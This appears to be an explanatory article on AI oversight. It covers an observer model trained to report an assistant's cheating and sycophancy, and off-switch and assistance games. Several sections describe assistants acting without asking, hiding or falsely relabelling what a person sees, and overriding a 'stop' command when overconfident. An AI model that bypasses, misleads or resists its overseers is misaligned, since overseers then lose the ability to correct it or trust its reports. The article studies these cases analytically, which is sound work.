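Two larger models that had the observer's training data but not the assistant's network scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that the observer benefits from access to the assistant's computation and not just from practice with the questions. Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming or easier to read. When the researchers questioned the retrained assistant directly, the score rose from 0.776 to 0.892, but they could not determine why.

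The results come from one model, Qwen3.6-27B, and the cheating test had only 40 cases. The observer answered without reasoning first, and when it did reason, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as an outside model scored by reading the transcript (0.822). The observer wasn't compared with methods that read the assistant's reasoning, or tested on models trained to have hidden goals.

This training avoids one of the problems with eliciting latent knowledge. Its labels come from what the assistant did, not from what an overseer believed after reading a transcript, so a reporter that only repeated the overseer's beliefs would lose marks. The tests also include some behaviour that an overseer could easily miss. For example, an overseer can't tell from a single transcript that the assistant changed its judgement to please the user, because they would also need to see what it says without the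 pressure. But the developers could check every answer in these tests by running the assistant again, so a good score doesn't guarantee a truthful reply to questions that nobody can check.

The researchers advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. They also consider it plausible that bad tendencies in the assistant could spread to the observer, since the two share a network.

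### Do language models represent what an overseer knows?

Lang and Forré's proposal works only if a language model can represent a person's mistaken beliefs as well as the truth. The better a model can do this, the greater the risk that it will exploit those beliefs. Lang and Forré cite studies that offer some indirect evidence about whether models have this ability. Researchers could sometimes tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. This finding suggests that a model can represent the truth separately from what it says, but doesn't show that it keeps track of what someone else believes.

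They also cite Binz and colleagues (2024), who trained a language model to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments. The model's internal activity could then be used to predict the brain activity of people doing the same task. It had apparently learned something about how people process a task, which is closer to what the proposal needs. But it was specially trained to predict people's behaviour, and an ordinary model told to think like an overseer might not have learned the same thing.

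Behaviour is weaker evidence that a model can work out what a person has seen. An assistant that changes its ethical judgement to please a user is responding to a stated opinion, so it doesn't have to work out what the user has seen. GPT-4 did have to reason about this in Kolb and Feigh's cooking game, but the researchers gave it a record of what each player should know. A stricter test would show a model the robot hand from both cameras and tell it that the overseer has only the front view. Researchers could then check whether the model's internal activity separately represents that the hand is empty and that the overseer thinks it is holding the ball.

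## Should an AI that knows more than its overseer defer?

An overseer can also step in before an AI system acts if the system uses *deferral*, which means leaving the decision to the person instead of acting at once. Deferral can give the decision to whoever knows less, even though it looks cautious. For example, the host who watches the dinner table by camera can't see the crack in the sixth plate, but a robot that defers would let the host decide whether to use that plate.

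Researchers use small assistance games, in which the person and the AI share one reward, to study whether an AI should defer. An AI with its own goals has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it can't pursue those goals once it is off. The harder question is whether an AI whose only goals are its overseer's could also have a reason to resist being switched off.

### The off-switch game

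*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering a single action. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to both of them, and the robot being off is worth 0. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

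Suppose the robot is deciding whether to open an old bottle of wine for the guests. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the host wanting the wine served and 0.3 to the host saving it.

| Robot's choice | Host wants it served | Host is saving it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the bottle | 4 | −6 | 1.0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes it and waits | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |

Waiting is best because the host stops the robot only when opening the bottle would be a mistake. The advantage over the next best choice is 1.8, which is the expected loss that the host prevents. If the person always decides correctly, the advantage of waiting is

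$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\big\}$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The argument works only because the host's decision depends on $U$. If lightning replaced the host and switched the robot off with the same probability, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and being off, which can't exceed the higher of the two. A robot that models its overseer's decision as a random event therefore has no reason to wait.

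Real overseers also make mistakes. If the host gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth $2.8 - 4.6e$, so the robot should still wait unless the host is wrong more than 39% of the time. If the robot were 95% sure that the host wanted the wine served, the limit would fall to about 7%. If the robot were certain, any chance of a mistake would be a reason to go ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear job and the toddler has little idea how to do it, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

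They also derive a general formula for the case in which the robot's probabilities for $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the expected gain from overrides being dependent on $U$, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the expected loss if overrides were random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a related proof that when people are less than fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

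In the calculations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but accomplish less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) describes the same balance between deferring and accomplishing more.

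### The File Deletion Game

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete files with an AI assistant's help. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained code for the job, either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code runs, both receive the payoff below, and if it doesn't, both receive 0.

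| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide from the version alone. She stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and lets it run on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. When it waits, the person still stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person who shares its goals, and both can expect to benefit.

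This happens only because the assistant can't tell her which code it has. If it could send one word, "legacy" or "modern", she would decide correctly every time and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed never does worse by deferring.

The same is true when the AI's observations are *redundant*, meaning that someone who already had the person's observations would learn nothing more about the state of the world from them. The original off-switch game is an example. If the person's observations are the redundant ones, the AI never needs to wait. Both results require only that one party know at least as much as the other, not that anyone know the full state.

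### Why a better-informed person may get fewer questions

It would be natural to expect an AI to defer more as the person learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it may defer less. In a second version of the game there are three equally likely operating systems and two types of code, A and B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

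At first the person can see only whether the version starts with 1 or 2. On versions starting with 1, running either code is worse on average than stopping it, so she stops the code on those and allows it on 2.0. The assistant always waits, and the average payoff is 1.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. With code B, she should stop it on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1. With code A, she should do the reverse, but she can't see the code and needs one rule for both. Her best rule is the one for code B, because it avoids the −5 payoff. That rule is wrong for code A, so the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only with code B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant asks half as often.

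Taking information away from the AI can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a program, though it sometimes adds new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the program is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

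An assistant that can distinguish all three levels goes ahead when there are many bugs and otherwise waits, so that an expert can refuse. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few bugs, because even an expert gains 0.5 on average if it goes ahead in the other two cases.

Letting the AI communicate slightly more can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an AI that can't send messages always defers to the human. With two possible messages, it almost never defers, though the average payoff rises from 7.5 to 9.75. With three, it can convey everything it has seen, and it can go back to always deferring.

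More information never lowers the payoff in these games as long as both sides play optimally. So if an AI starts asking permission less often, its developer can't conclude from this alone that it has become worse for the person. But if the person draws no conclusions from the fact that the AI is asking, giving them more information can lower the payoff, so the AI may do better by keeping them less informed.

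### Hiding information to help

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that interfere with what a person observes. An action is *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, for example by deleting parts or adding noise, without knowing anything else about the world.

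In the earlier CUDA example, ratings gave the assistant an incentive to hide errors. Sharing a reward with the person removes that incentive. In Emmons and colleagues' version, the log is off by default, and installing CUDA works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, she shouldn't risk it, so the payoff is 0. With a log, she can run the experiment only when the installation worked, so the average payoff is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though this exposes its failures.

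But an assistant that shares the person's reward can still have three reasons to interfere.

One reason is to pass on something only the assistant knows. In another example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but cannot tell her. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list.

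A person who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shortened list that every version on it is compatible, even though the list by itself seems to contain less information than the full one. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its individual actions do. If the assistant can send unlimited messages or has no private information, the individual actions don't need to interfere either. Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

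An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job, and both use ordinary processors. The assistant changes the display so that one appears to have graphics processors. Her choice reveals which kind she prefers, and the assistant uses that preference when it later schedules a job for her.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities. That defence suits the shortened list better than the relabelled computer, since a person who believed the label would be mistaken. The assistant doesn't need the trick if the person can tell it what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be tiresome. But one question about processors could cover many later jobs.

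The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting. With the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0, chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. She then averages 3.86, so the assistant should show her the summary.

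The benefit is small and depends heavily on the model of the person. Someone who has read in the manual that the first setting is slightly better has no reason to choose the second one 27% of the time. A short summary may well help a busy reader because it is easier to read, but this calculation leaves out ease of reading.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, each with a value that is the sum of two qualities. The simulated person sees only the first quality, and the assistant sees the second for some of the products. The assistant can hide products from the person but can't talk to them. Across 30,000 trials per setting, an assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing. The best number of products to hide rose as the assistant knew more, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also discards what the person knew about it. When the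 person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which makes the choice for them.

### A warning the operator doesn't recognize

Deferral also fails if the person doesn't realize why the AI is asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the grasp will probably topple the stack, but the operator on the floor can't see this.

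For an operator who cares about safety as well as speed, a grasp from a sound shelf is worth +430 on average and one from the broken shelf −840. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that something is wrong, so she expects

$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$$

This is better than the 0 she would get by stopping the robot. If it asks her and she doesn't treat the question as evidence, she tells it to go ahead. Asking has a cost of 100, so the payoffs with the broken shelf are:

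| | Operator ignores the fact that it asked | Operator reads the question as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes ahead | −840 | −840 |
| Robot asks | −940 | −100 |

If the robot expects the operator to ignore the warning, it does better not to ask, and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only about hazards, the question raises her estimate of the danger from 0.3 to 1 and she stops the grasp. The robot doesn't know whether it is working with a cautious operator like her or one who would want the item regardless, and it gives each a probability of 0.5. Asking about a hazard is then worth 0.5 × 840 − 100, or 320, and is worthwhile if the probability of a cautious operator is above 0.12.

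An operator who ignores the warning would intervene only if she already thought the chance of a hazard was above 0.34. Tong attributes the gap to communication that isn't *credible*, meaning the listener has no reason to draw a conclusion from it.

A robot can lose credibility by asking too often. Suppose only 5% of grasps are hazardous. If the robot asked about all of these and more than roughly 10% of the safe ones, the chance that a grasp it asked about was hazardous would fall below 0.34, and even an operator who interpreted the questions perfectly would be right to ignore them.

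Repetition can fix the problem if the same fault persists. After a grasp from the broken shelf, the operator sees a toppled stack or a dropped item 90% of the time. Neither happens with a sound shelf, so she can usually tell from one accident that the shelf is broken. The robot can also keep asking. In Tong's model, the operator ignores the first question but takes it into account before the next grasp, and stops the robot from then on. If the chance that the operator is cautious is above $0.12/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next round relative to this one, repeated asking is better than never asking. Tong doesn't compare repeated asking with learning from accidents. Repeated asking also requires the operator to know that the robot asks only about hazards, which she failed to consider the first time.

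The example depends on how little the robot can do. It can't say that the bracket is broken, and it can't withdraw its proposal, although the robot in the original off-switch game could switch itself off. Either option would let the robot prevent the accident even if the operator didn't understand why it was asking.

### What the proofs take for granted

These results come from proofs, small worked examples and one simulation. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work. Woodward and colleagues (2020), whom they cite, found that neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to share information and ask questions. This is some evidence that AI systems can learn cooperative communication, but it doesn't show how people would respond to an AI that sometimes bypasses them for their own good.

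The most important assumption is that the AI shares the person's reward and assigns the right probabilities to what that reward is. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that developers need an off switch because the first version of a system may contain errors. Suppose a programming error makes the robot 99% sure that the host wants the old wine served, and it thinks the host misspeaks 10% of the time. If the host says "stop", the robot would attribute the instruction to a slip of the tongue, because it is still 92% sure that the host wants the wine served and opening the bottle has an expected value of 3.2.

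The same can happen without an error if the AI has learned all it can and has almost no uncertainty left. Overruling the host might then be harmless, but only if what the AI has learned is true.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes three other assumptions of the off-switch game, one of which is that the game has a single round. Suppose it has 100 rounds, and the robot can take an action worth −1 or another worth +1. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot now knows that the first action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to try the second, so it stays on and proposes that instead. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", fixes this, because telling the robot to shut down then means that no other action is worth taking.

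Another assumption is that people judge proposals correctly. They are less likely to do so as plans get longer, which gives the robot more reason to override them. The robot could propose one small step at a time, but then it would be asking constantly. The third assumption is that asking has no penalty, yet a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. If the penalty for asking about the wine were above 1.8, the robot should open the bottle without asking.

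The games also assume that both sides know the rules and can work out each other's policy. Garber and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead about the other player. They also prove that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. People are therefore unlikely to interpret an AI's silence exactly as the theory requires.

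Other AI systems can give an AI another reason not to wait for approval. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, studies what happens when several AI systems interact. If two rival systems each expect the other to act without consulting anyone, waiting could give the rival an advantage. Both may then go ahead, even though each would have deferred if it were the only one.

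### Deferring at a cost

In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that always waits gives up an average payoff of 0.75 per request. The main argument for accepting such a loss is that, as Garber and colleagues note, a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about, so the policy that maximizes it isn't always desirable.

Deferral protects people from an AI's errors only when they know something that the AI has got wrong. Suppose the assistant expects legacy code to fail harmlessly on version 2.0, with a payoff of −1, but the code actually deletes the wrong files, with a payoff of −9. Running legacy code without asking then gives an average payoff of −0.25. If the assistant always waited, a person who knew about the danger would stop the code on both versions, for an average of 0. But if she shared the assistant's mistake, she would allow all code on version 2.0, and the average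 would be −1.

Developers could rank deference strictly above every other reward, so that no benefit could justify bypassing the person. They could also make shutdown independent of the AI's estimates. MIRI's *New paper*, which summarizes Carey's argument, suggests relying on one small, verified part of the system instead of requiring all its probabilities and rewards to be correct. A mistake about the wine, or about people's tendency to misspeak, would then not affect the off switch.

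Strict deference can leave a decision to someone badly placed to make it, such as the toddler in the car or the operator who can't see the bracket. It also uses up people's attention, and an overseer who approves hundreds of trivial requests may miss the one that matters. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating deference as a matter of degree. In their examples, the robots that broke the strict rule mostly paused or looked for a better option. They were unlikely to go ahead with an action the person had just rejected, which would be much more dangerous.

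Much of the conflict disappears if the AI says what it knows and then defers. In the File Deletion Game this is worth 2, more than always waiting or sometimes acting alone. Developers should therefore try to improve what the AI can tell people before letting it bypass them. However, the person can believe the AI when it calls the code "legacy" only because the two share a reward. If its goals differed from hers, it could get her approval by describing the code falsely, and she would have no way to check. An off switch matters most with such an AI, whose explanations she has the least reason to trust.
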